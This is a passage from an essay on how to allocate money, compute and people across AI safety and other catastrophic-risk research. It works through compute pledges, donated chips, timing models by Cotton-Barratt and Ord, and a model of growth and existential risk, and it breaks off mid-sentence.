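The promise was also so vague that OpenAI could have kept it in very different ways. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. And the 20% applied to the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which growth would soon make a small part of the total. You finds that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If compute grew at that rate, the total after three years would be 27 times the original. Even on the most generous reading, the team's yearly allowance would then be

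0.20 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.7%

of what the company had. A promise of 20% of current compute, recalculated each quarter, would have been far more valuable.

Anthropic's 6% figure for safety's share of compute covers one week. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. It also notes, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. Safety's share of compute may therefore differ from its share of the overall effort.

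In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is separate from the 20% in its old pledge. Monitoring may stop an AI agent from doing damage today, but it is a running cost, and a company could spend heavily on it without learning how to build a safer model.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose reports that would separate these categories. Each company would log all its workloads in chip-hours, sort them by category, and publish each category's share as often as every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as adding nothing to capabilities, and an outside auditor would check the whole report. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could hold the error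 to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead them. If that means 6% of all compute, the reports could show that a company had moved most of its chips away from capability research, but they would be too imprecise to confirm a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

To give safety research more chips, a company would have to take them from customers or from capability research. Gan's model compares the two options by how much customers lose. Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models, and everyone lives longer with each level of risk along the way. If customers would gain more than a certain amount from the finished technology, they lose least when the chips come from customers alone. Below that threshold, it is better to take some from capability research as well.

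With the baseline settings in Gan's model, shifting extra compute from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. These reductions depend on an assumption about how much each unit of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured. For anyone drafting a pledge, a more useful result is that, among the fixed shares Gan tested, committing before anyone knew how productive safety research would be had little downside unless that research also sped up capabilities, so uncertainty about what researchers would do with the chips is a weak reason to promise nothing.

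### Public and donated machines

Governments are buying research computers on a scale that safety groups could not match. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* describes up to £2 billion of investment, including an AI Research Resource for scientists. In the United States, Nvidia (2025) announced a machine with 100,000 of its Blackwell chips for public researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, and a second with 10,000. A year's use of 1% of the larger machine would be worth about $83 million at the November 2026 rent for a B200, one type of Blackwell chip.

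Safety researchers have to compete for computing time with every other science, and with companies. Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* features start-ups using the British supercomputer Isambard-AI, including Cosine, which is training a model to write software. Cosine's chief executive says the company already had the people and the data but had never had this much compute. His claim comes from a chip seller's blog, but the shortage he describes is believable. Cosine's project uses public compute for capability research.

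Nvidia's October 2026 commitment is narrower, covering only research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia will provide $50 million of compute a year for five years through British cloud companies. Most is for the wider British research community, and the rest supports Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD (led by Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). The line between safety and capability research is blurred here too, since BOLD studies how AI systems learn and adapt, and SOFAIR is exploring new open-source designs. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so its researchers will still need permission from foreign companies to study the largest models.

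How much computing $50 million provides depends on the price Nvidia uses to value the chips. At $2.74 an hour, it would run nearly 2,100 H100s continuously for a year, enough for 36 projects of 500,000 chip-hours each. At $4.50, it would run about 1,270, enough for 22 projects. To make the size of a gift clear, a donor should state the number and type of chips and the hours.

### Why are chips so expensive?

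For years, AI companies could expand by taking over capacity built for other uses. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before ChatGPT, factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI designs. It estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, and expects some of the advantages behind that growth to run out. H100 rental prices rose during 2026 despite the new supply, so demand must have grown even faster.

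AI computing needs processors, memory and electricity together. An AI chip is useless without very fast memory mounted beside the processor, and only a few companies make that memory in quantity, so a shortage of it can hold up finished processors. The chips then need a building with enough electricity, and getting a large new supply of power to the site is slow. The electricity is a small part of the price of computing. An H100 with its share of the cooling uses roughly 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 10–15 cents to an hour's rent.

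Safety researchers can't do much about the shortage of compute, but they buy so little that it affects them mainly through the price. Someone with $3 million who wants 1,000 H100s for a month can probably find them. Researchers outside the AI companies can therefore mostly solve a shortage of compute with money, unless they want to study a model they can't download.

### Dollars, credits or reserved machines?

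A funder can give a research group money, credits with one cloud company, or machines reserved for its use. Money usually buys the most. If a cloud company donates $1 million in credits and charges its list price of $4.50 per H100-hour, the group gets about 222,000 hours. With $1 million in cash, it could look for the $2.74 rate and get about 365,000 hours, or hire someone if it needed fewer chips than expected. To a group that can shop around, the credits are worth about 61 cents on the dollar. They may still be a good gift if the company would never have given cash.

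Reserved machines suit a group with steady work. If a reservation costs $2.74 an hour whether or not anyone uses the chip, and on-demand time costs $4.50, the reservation is cheaper once the chips are busy for more than

2.74 ÷ 4.50 ≈ 61%

of the time. A team that trains models all year will pass that point, but one that runs a large experiment every few months won't. A reservation also protects the group when rents rise, as they did in 2026, though it would lose out if they fell.

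Small groups may also lack the staff to run a large cluster. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife have bought about $108.3 million of computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave for universities and non-profits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Huang Foundation Donates $108M CoreWeave Compute for AI Research*. Nvidia plans to lend engineers to some recipients, which could be more useful than extra chips to a laboratory that has no engineer. Several groups could also share one reserved cluster and the engineers to run it, which would keep the machines busy and spread the cost.

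### Laboratories, crop trials and pilot plants

Outside AI, some research equipment takes years to build, and nobody can rent it by the hour. David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, gives two examples in a comment on Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026): researchers need to grow plants under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and to build pilot factories.

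Crop trials are slow because plants take time to grow. If a variety takes four months to ripen and each trial depends on the results of the last, three trials take a year, and extra growth chambers only let the team test more varieties at once. A pilot factory for emergency food needs a design, a site, permits and equipment before anyone learns whether the process works outside a laboratory. The $30,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Denkenberger's organisation in 2025 could pay for a computer model of food supplies, but not for a factory.

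Biosecurity research also varies in the facilities it needs. Experiments on dangerous viruses need laboratories with sealed rooms, filtered air and specially trained staff, but plenty of other work doesn't. According to Manifund, BlueDot lists ten biosecurity projects it wants someone to start with a grant of $20,000–200,000 over 6 to 12 months, which is far too little to build such a laboratory. If funders look only for quick projects, they will find enough to support, but the field could still reach an emergency without the facilities it needs.

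### Is AI safety short of compute, or of ideas and people?

The best evidence for a compute shortage comes from inside OpenAI. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of chips held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, and its co-leader Jan Leike wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team was capable and OpenAI had a great many chips, but the company's leaders chose to use them elsewhere. Kahn's sources thought the team had also lost its influence, because Ilya Sutskever, its other leader, was the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for its share.

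Funders outside the companies see a shortage of people instead. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Good teams can still lack computing power, however. Coefficient Giving also encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger compute budgets, which suggests that some had been asking for too little.

A funder could test which of her grantees are short of computing power by offering each one $300,000 to spend as it liked. That would pay for another researcher for a year or about 109,000 H100-hours at $2.74 each, enough to run 12 chips all year. The groups that chose the chips would be the ones short of computing power. Theorists would nearly all choose the researcher, if they could find one who needed little supervision. Groups that experiment on open models might well split, depending on how many chips they already had.

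The answers would probably understate the value of compute, because people plan research around the equipment they expect to have. A student who has only used one chip has had little reason to design an experiment for a thousand. OpenAI's team made ambitious plans after the company promised the team a fifth of its compute. A funder who wants more ambitious ideas from universities may therefore have to promise chips before anyone asks for them, and accept that some will sit unused at first.

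On this evidence, theory and most tests through paid access are limited more by people than by compute, which costs less for these tests than a few weeks of a researcher's salary. Compute matters more for large experiments on open models, and donors can buy it. Frontier training experiments are limited by the need for companies' permission. Companies could allow more of them by reserving some training compute for experiments that outsiders design and company staff run, so that the weights stay inside the company.

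## Why favour work that has few resources and little time?

One way to set priorities is to ask which work is shortest of resources today and has the least time left. The argument for choosing this way has four premises:

1. For the next year or two, the money, people and chips that a field can actually use are more or less fixed.
2. An extra unit of any of them does most good where people will have done the least work, or where a shortage is holding up everything else.
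3. Work with a near deadline has only today's resources to draw on, whereas work with a distant deadline will also get whatever arrives in the meantime.
4. Nobody can forecast reliably how fast resources will grow.

The next dollar or researcher-year should therefore go to work that has few resources and little time.

A field's funding can grow without increasing the resources it can use, because supervisors take years to train. The work that delays the rest isn't always the work with the smallest budget, so a funder who looks only for small budgets would overlook the option of paying for another grantmaker in a well-funded field.

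Forecasts of resources have been poor. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023), the field lost several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding when the FTX Future Fund collapsed. In 2026, by contrast, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than twice the top of its planned range. But a funder who stops forecasting and plans around today's shortages is still assuming that they will last.

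### Cotton-Barratt's model

In his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt turned the argument into a formal model. He compared safety work that would help if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in 20 to 70 years. He left out later arrival dates because work done in 2015 would matter less in those cases.

He starts from uncertainty about when AI will arrive. If it comes soon, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each will have made a larger difference. If it comes in 50 years, many more people will have worked on the problem in a richer world, and an extra year of one researcher's work in 2015 would have added little to the total. An early arrival can therefore deserve more attention than its probability alone suggests.

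The model gives each problem three numbers. The chance of having to face it is p, the total work that people will have done on it by the deadline is r, and the relevance of work done today is n. Today's work is usually more relevant to an early arrival, since researchers can see more clearly what would help. With logarithmic returns,

value of one more unit of work = p × n / r

To compare the two problems, Cotton-Barratt needed only ratios, and he collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

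| Ratio | Median | Range | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 | 8 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 | 5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4–30 | 5 |
| Work done so far, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1–10 | 5 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as one on the later problem.

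This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt built a second model that assumes the opposite. In it, work on each problem grows exponentially because existing work leads to more, so someone who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher for good. Under logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so having little time is no longer a reason to favour the early problem. Its only remaining advantage is that less work has been done on it, which makes the total easier to raise by 1%. The value of work on the early problem relative to the later one becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable.

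Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither problem was hundreds of times more valuable to work on than the other, so an unusually good project on one would often beat a typical project on the other. He thought people working on the later problem should mainly try to attract more people to it. He also saw weak support for shifting some effort towards early AI.

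The first model provides only weak evidence, because its answer would be 0.12 if every guess took its lowest value and 153 if every guess took its highest. The guesses also came from colleagues at one institute, who discussed the probabilities together before giving them. Cotton-Barratt said that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion.

He had a second reason, independent of the model, for thinking that people neglected the early case. Suppose the chance of AI arriving soon is 1%. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for it will appear to have wasted them 99 times out of 100. Few people will volunteer for that, even if the work is worth doing. He announced the paper in *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), and a reader asked what such work would look like. In reply, he suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, ways to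 contain an AI system, and good data on human values. He added that all three might turn out to be useless.

More than half of his 20-year window has now passed, and the inputs have changed, with partly offsetting effects. Ord's median date for transformative AI, 2038, is only three years after the window closes, so early arrival no longer looks very unlikely. But the prospect of early AI has drawn in far more people and money than the field had in 2015, which makes that scenario less neglected.

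### A worked example

Suppose advanced AI has a 0.2 probability of arriving early, after the field has done 3 units of safety work, and a 0.8 probability of arriving late, after 60 units. One unit could be 1,000 researcher-years. If the field starts from McAleese's count of 1,100 people and grows 20% a year, it would reach 3 units in about two and a half years and 60 in just under fourteen.

With logarithmic returns, and today's work equally relevant to both cases, the next unit is worth

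early: 0.2 ÷ 3 = 0.067

late: 0.8 ÷ 60 = 0.013

Only the ratio between these numbers is meaningful. Early arrival is a quarter as likely, but the next unit aimed at it is worth five times as much because the field will have done a twentieth of the work.

The early case would keep its advantage until it had 15 units, since 0.2 ÷ 15 is also 0.013. That is 12 more units than the field could otherwise manage in time, so on these figures anyone who can usefully work on the early case should do so. Because this conclusion is so strong, the inputs deserve careful checking.

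The most doubtful input is the chance that the work succeeds. The calculation treats a unit of work as equally productive in both cases, apart from diminishing returns. But some work can't pay off in two and a half years, however few people are doing it. The table shows how the result changes when a unit of work aimed at the early case is less likely to succeed than the formula implies.

| Early work's chance of success, compared with the formula | Value of next early unit | Value of next late unit | Better choice |
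|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.067 | 0.013 | Early, by 5 times |
| Half | 0.033 | 0.013 | Early, by 2.5 times |
| One-fifth | 0.013 | 0.013 | Equal |
| One-tenth | 0.007 | 0.013 | Late, by 2 times |

The ranking reverses at one-fifth. A tool for monitoring today's AI agents might well stay above that threshold, because a team could finish it within a year. A research programme with five one-year stages has no chance of finishing in time. So even if a funder decides that early AI is the neglected scenario, she still has to ask whether each project could work that fast.

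The shape of the returns matters nearly as much, and Cotton-Barratt warned that his conclusions depended heavily on it. In his simulation of 100 problems, doubling the work cut the value of the next unit by a factor of only about 1.4, instead of 2. If that factor held from 3 units to 60, the early case's advantage would shrink from 5 times to about 1.1 times. With the factor of 1.9 from his simulation of 200 problems, the advantage would be about 4 times.

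Unreliable forecasts also raise the value of work on the late case, which complicates an argument that takes them as a premise. Suppose the late total is equally likely to be 20 or 100 units, which still averages 60. The next late unit is then worth 0.04 if the total is 20 and 0.008 if it is 100, or 0.024 on average, and the early advantage falls from 5 times to 2.8. Work aimed at the late case therefore insures against resources growing less than expected. Cotton-Barratt's paper accounts for this by averaging 1/r rather than r, but a calculation that uses only a best guess for future resources will miss it.

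### Are early scenarios a better target?

The example also treats success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, disputes this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It sets aside how likely each date is and asks how much good someone could do if that date proved correct, which it calls leverage.

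Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that escapes it goes on to do well. So

value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Two Forethought researchers each estimated the last term by multiplying four probabilities. These were the chances that no group of fewer than 20 people seizes control of almost everything, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values hold power, and that those values survive later reflection and bargaining.

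| AI research fully automated by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

An early date scores badly because progress would probably be very fast, which makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The first researcher put the chance of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027 and 10% for 2035. A late date scores badly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, are more likely to be in the lead. (The first researcher's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which narrows that gap a little.)

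The two researchers disagree by a factor of three to five about how well the future is likely to go, but both rate 2035 above 2027, one by 29% and the other by 54%. Their agreement isn't strong evidence, because they shared arguments and write that they could easily have put 2027 first on a different day.

Even taken at face value, the correction is too small to reverse the worked example. Raising the value of late work by 29–54% reduces the advantage of early work from 5 times to 3.2–3.9 times. Late work then ranks higher if early work's chance of success falls below 26–31% of the assumed value, rather than below 20%. Moving the late date to 2045 would strengthen the case for early work, because both researchers rate the future after 2045 slightly or substantially below the one after 2027.

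Forethought's other considerations matter more. A longer timeline lets the field build up money, trained people and knowledge before the critical period. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, from which AI safety has drawn much of its money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. From 2027 to 2035, that rate would multiply a resource by two to six. In the unadjusted example, a unit put into growth would match a unit of early work in value if it grew by 22% a year over that period. But a community's average growth isn't the same as the return on an extra dollar, and communities can shrink. Forethought also notes that governments and other donors would have longer to notice the risk, which leaves less for today's funders to do.

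The balance between these considerations depends on what someone can contribute. For work against AI takeover, Forethought thinks leverage is probably highest if AI research becomes fully automated in 2–10 years. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should give more weight to the near end of that range. Funders should give more weight to the far end, because there is too little time to hire and train the people needed to usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by 2027. With more time, funders might also be able to pay for human-level AI researchers that are still under control, in whatever numbers the computing power allowed.

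This fits the shortages of staff and supervisors in AI safety better than a general rule about short timelines. In the example, an experienced researcher's time may keep most of its assumed value in the early case, while the value of the hundred-millionth dollar may fall well below a fifth. The funder could reasonably ask her best grantees to concentrate on the next three years while planning to spend much of her money after that.

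Forethought reaches a different answer for work on what happens if humanity avoids a takeover, such as preventing coups or protecting public debate from AI-generated propaganda. This work is worth nothing if a takeover happens anyway, and Forethought expects humanity to be more likely to avoid one if advanced AI arrives later. It therefore tentatively recommends that people doing this work focus on scenarios in which advanced AI is more than ten years away. It was unsure whether they could achieve more in those scenarios, because they would understand the problems better but would probably have less influence over whoever was building the most advanced AI.

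### Planning for several dates at once

Cotton-Barratt compares two periods and Forethought compares three dates. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord asks people to plan for the whole range of arrival dates for advanced AI that informed forecasters find credible. He breaks Kokotajlo's forecast down by American presidential term, with a 28% chance that advanced AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

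Ord compares uncertainty about when AGI will arrive to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July, he says the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, so that it doesn't waste the extra years if the eruption comes later. The mayor can't pick whichever forecast is most convenient, and waiting for the experts to agree amounts to relying on evacuation alone.

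Ord uses the example of writing a book, which he reckons takes about five years to have an effect, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. That loss is small compared with the differences between projects, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5–10 years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after they account for how soon transformative AI might arrive.

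Ord accepts that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and says this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. In the worked example, a slow project loses only a fifth of its value to the risk that AI arrives early, but fast work is five times as valuable because the early case is neglected. Someone who considered only the risk of finishing too late would greatly underrate the fast work.

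He also points out that the leading AI companies, the technology and the governments in charge may all be different by 2035, which the formula leaves out. Work tailored to today's may then lose its value even if the subject still matters. He concludes that a funder with long-term plans should prefer knowledge and institutions that would survive such changes over, say, close ties with whichever company is ahead.

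Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, but that people already working on AI safety may be betting on it rather than just hedging. He isn't sure, because nobody can see everyone's plans. Readers of his essay disagreed. One put the chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years at 50%, which would halve the value of a five-year project. The same reader argued that work aimed at early AI usually stays useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late AI tends to transfer less well. In the worked example, if half of each unit of early work carried over, the unit's value would rise only from 0.067 to 0.073, a gain too small to affect priorities much.

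Another reader thought the community was preparing badly for early AI, not preparing too much. The sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to have solved alignment, so he wanted more work on buying time. He also knew of almost no research on how to solve other AI problems on a short timeline. This is the same question as the flip at one-fifth. If alignment research is too unlikely to succeed in the early case, a funder can look for other work that would help there before giving up on that case.

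In the interview, Ord recommends that people specialise and let the community as a whole cover the range of work. A person with something to contribute now should carry on, and another with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't drop it. However, somebody has to track the total, because the early advantage in the example ends after 12 more units. If 50 funders each do the calculation with the figure of 3 units, without knowing the others' plans, they can easily send too much in total.

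Careers advisers are already redirecting people towards AI. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the organisation would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because recent AI progress had been faster than expected. It kept the entry-level jobs. This split suits the present shortage of supervisors in AI safety, whether or not that was the reason for it. If the shortage eases, 80,000 Hours can easily reverse the policy, but a 45-year-old who has changed profession will find it harder to go back.

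### What happened to the advice of 2023?

The field's main shortage has changed at least twice since 2022, which gives a rough test of choosing work by what is scarce at the time. For several years, grantmakers had said they had more money than good projects. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) reports that this had reversed by the summer of 2023. The writer, who was living on a Long-Term Future Fund grant, relied on conversations with grantmakers.

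EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund had been spending about $1 million a month and had $992,870 left on 3 July, about one month's spending. The fund had raised its funding bar so much that 28% of its grants from earlier in 2022 would not have met the new bar.

*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* argued that donors who had held back should give now. It suggested that applicants might do better to ask for less, and that if the funding shortage lasted, people might do more good by earning a high salary and donating from it. Grants for recruitment and for training juniors made "a lot less sense", it argued, because there was no money to employ the people they produced. Someone at FAR AI replied that the group would still rather hire a good researcher than receive that person's donations, though "the math is getting a lot closer".

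Three years later, the situation had almost reversed. In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and that the shortage was now of grantmakers. Manifund lists only two full-time AI safety staff at the OpenAI Foundation to give away its $250 million. The advice changed accordingly. *Preparing for a Flush Future* predicts that earning to give will become less valuable as returns diminish, and suggests that movement-building may become more valuable.

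The 2023 advice was right about donations. Money given that July could keep a researcher employed that August, and nothing that happened in 2026 changes that. The advice was much less reliable for choices that take years to produce results. Someone who began a career in finance in 2023 in order to donate would be reaching a good salary just as money became easier to find, whereas someone who began research training that year might by now be ready to supervise a junior or assess grants, which is the kind of help the field lacks. Any funder who cut training because of the shortage saved money then but has fewer experienced people to choose from today. It is unclear how many funders did this, and some of the people they would have trained would have left the field anyway.

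The post raised the possibility that the shortage was temporary, suggesting that researchers might have moved into the field faster than funders. It also warned that committing to earning to give would be a bet on the shortage lasting. It was reasonable to note what was scarce in 2023, but it would have been a mistake to rely on those shortages for a decision whose results arrived in 2026.

The current advice could become outdated in the same way. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and says that a similar amount could arrive every year if donations from AI company wealth take off. A student who trains as a grantmaker because of that forecast is betting that the money will arrive and that funders won't find a way to distribute it with fewer staff. If she is wrong, she will probably still do useful work, but the case for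 choosing grantmaking over research would be weaker.

### Research that takes a decade

A ten-year project on AI safety can't help if transformative AI comes in five years. On Ord's figures, the chance of AI arriving before the project ends is between 20% and 50%, so the project keeps between half and four-fifths of its value. In the worked example, the project helps only in the late case, where the next unit is worth 0.013, and it would have to be five times as productive as ordinary late-case work to match early-case work. That is a large multiple, but Ord points out that founding a field or an institution can have 10 or 100 times the effect of the alternative.

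Having little time can also be a reason to favour slow research, because a project's urgency depends on the latest date it can start, and long projects must start well before their deadlines. A one-year project due by 2030 can wait until 2029, but a ten-year project due by 2038 must begin by 2028. A funder who ranks them by deadline would put off the ten-year project, even though it has to start first. Extra money later wouldn't make up for the delay if each stage depends on the one before.

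Coefficient Giving cites its own history as evidence for starting early. From 2015 it mainly funded training and young research centres, with a lot of freedom to explore, and it says the benefits of this early work compounded. This is a funder describing its own success, and a good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was wise. But much of what it paid for, such as experienced researchers, cannot be bought quickly in 2026, even with $1 billion.

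Risks that don't have a likely arrival date are easier to plan for. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 5% over the next hundred years, as Ord has estimated, and is spread evenly, the chance of one in the next ten years is about 0.5%. The possibility that war comes before a decade of trials on crops for a nuclear winter is finished would therefore reduce the trials' expected value by only about 0.5%. Lack of time, a strong objection to slow AI research, is hardly an objection to these trials, and the little money they receive is a reason to start them.

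## Why take account of the resources that will exist later?

A field that grows 20% a year is six times as large after ten years. If its members do 1 unit of research in the first year, they will have done about 26 units by the end of the tenth, so the first year contributes less than 4% of the total. The larger field could probably have repeated most of the first year's experiments easily. But recruiting and training researchers in the first year helps determine how much research the field does in the other nine.

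If far more money, people and knowledge will be available later, today's resources should go to work that later resources cannot replace. This argument depends on the growth happening before the danger arrives.

### Which work can't wait?

Toby Ord made the argument in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research and policy group. He named five factors that make the value of an hour's work depend on when someone does it.

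The only reason to wait is nearsightedness, which means that distant threats are hard to make out, so people easily waste research on them. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might then find that another risk was more serious, that AI companies would have done the same research anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Designing tests for a type of AI system that nobody has built yet is one task to leave for later.

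The other four factors favour starting early:

- Course setting means finding out whether people are working on the right things. A study of whether the survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild an advanced civilisation might redirect funding for decades, and some of that benefit disappears with each year of delay.
- Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do. A team that builds reliable software for running experiments can use it in every later project.
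- Growth adds to the labour or money available later. Supervising a newcomer's first research project is an example, because she may go on to supervise others.
- Serial depth favours an early start on work whose stages can't overlap, such as trials of crops for a nuclear winter.

Ord concluded that people should put more of the next decade's effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades. He thought that specific research done in 2014 might well be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. If both figures use the same hour of later research as a baseline, an hour of recruiting would be worth a hundred hours of immediate research. He had no data for either figure. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is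 real, earns a subject academic respect, or gives a new movement something concrete to show its supporters.

Part of this argument no longer holds for AI. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, and he concluded that there were 25 to 35 years to prepare. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, which leaves 12 years. Researchers can also foresee the risks better than they could then, because they can experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Nuclear war has no expected date, so his reasons for starting by building up people and institutions apply to it about as well as they did in 2014.

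When the Effective Altruism Forum promoted the essay again twelve years later, it asked readers whether the community should have put more into increasing its money, influence and numbers. One reader said that energy and talent had been "sucked out of good growth engines multiple times". Another based his answer on his view that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. These are only impressions, but Coefficient Giving also credits its early spending on training for much of what it can fund today.

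### When does a year of training pay?

Suppose a senior researcher has a free year, and the field has T years before its deadline. She can do 1 unit of research herself, or she can train three juniors. Two of them would have joined the field anyway or will soon leave it, so her training adds one researcher, who starts the following year and does half as much each year as she does. If a is the extra research per year,

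research gained from training = a × (T − 1)

Training is better than research when T is more than 1 + 1/a. Here a is 0.5, so training is better if the deadline is more than three years away. The last column of the table shows the case where the extra researcher also brings in others, so the added work grows 10% a year.

| Years to the deadline | Her own research | Training, no further growth | Training, 10% growth |
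|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 1 | 9.5 | 25.6 |

With two years left, she should do the research. With ten, training yields several times as much.

Ord estimated that one early hour of recruiting would yield a hundred later hours. By the same sums, she would need 33 years to get a hundredfold return if the added work grew 10% a year, and about 21 years if it grew 20%. Someone expecting AI between 2040 and 2050 could have reached that return. With 12 years left, even 20% growth returns only about 16 units.

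The return is also smaller if growth levels off, as Ord expected it to once the easiest recruits had joined. In that case, an early recruit may only have brought forward the date when the movement stopped growing. He suggested treating such cases as self-improvement. For example, an organisation that learns to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000 has made a large gain, but one that doesn't keep compounding.

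Nobody knows the deadline, and research is more valuable if it comes early because fewer people will have worked on the problem. In the earlier example, AI had a 0.2 chance of arriving after about two and a half years and 3 units of work, and a 0.8 chance of arriving after nearly 14 years and 60 units. A unit of research that helps in both cases is worth 0.2 ÷ 3 + 0.8 ÷ 60 = 0.08. Training adds 0.75 units of research in the early case and about 6.5 in the late one, so it is worth about 0.14. Training is therefore the better choice overall, although doing the research directly would be better if AI arrives early.

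Training beats research only by a small margin, and it does worse than research if a is below about 0.29. That could easily happen if the extra researcher needs constant supervision or can't find a paid job. A senior researcher should probably finish an urgent project if nobody else could do it.

### Does a richer world become safer?

Ord treats the danger as given and asks when to work on it, but economic growth might change the danger itself. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely in the long run.

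Their simplest model has a yearly risk of catastrophe, δ, that depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the risk over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and

chance of long-term survival = e^(−X)

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress at level A) dA

Dividing by speed means that the faster a civilisation passes through a dangerous stage, the less total risk it faces from that stage. If a stage carries a yearly risk of 0.2% and lasts 50 years, it adds 0.1 to X, and the chance of surviving it is about 90%. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance is about 95%.

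Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the yearly risks of catastrophe add up to a finite total, which requires the yearly risk to fall towards zero eventually. If it never does, catastrophe is certain however fast progress is, so faster progress can't make matters worse. Stopping progress wouldn't help, because the yearly risk would then stay above zero for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

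This gives no reason to expect risk to fall. Their second model supplies one by letting people pay for safety:

consumption = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, giving up the rest to reduce risk. The exponent α measures how fast technology raises risk, β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it, and δ̄ sets the overall scale. A planner chooses x over time to maximise expected well-being, even if she cares little about the distant future.

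In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a great deal and the future is worth less, so the planner gives up nothing. Risk then grows at α times the economy's growth rate, g. As people become richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share on safety. Risk rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the idea that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it can afford to clean up. In the long run, the yearly risk falls at a rate of

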